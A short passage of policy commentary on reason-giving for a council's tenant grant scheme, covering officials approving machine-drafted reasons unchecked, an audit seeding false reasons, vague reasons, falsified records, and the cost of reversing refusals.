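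Officials may also approve reasons without checking them. People can improve on a model when they use their own judgment. Pamuk cites research by Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues, who argue that child-welfare workers in Allegheny County reduced racial disparities in the screening tool's recommendations because they distrusted it. An official with hundreds of files and a fluent draft explanation for each may be less careful. The city could test this by adding 50 files with false reasons to the queue. If officials approved 45 of them, their signatures would be weak evidence that they had checked the reasons in other files.

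Officials who know that a reason will bind them may write vaguer ones, such as "after considering all the circumstances", which commits the office to nothing. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners about the effects of keeping records for accountability. Most of those who had noticed a change in their organisation thought it was for the better, but some described colleagues who altered the timing or content of records, or falsified them. To discourage vagueness, the office could treat a reason that would fit any refusal as no reason, and approve the grant.

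Reversing decisions costs money too. If the fund has run out by the time the tenant wins her challenge, the official may agree that the reason for refusing her was unsound and still be unable to pay her. The council could hold back part of the budget for such cases, but it would then have to justify that choice to the applicants who miss out on a grant as a result.
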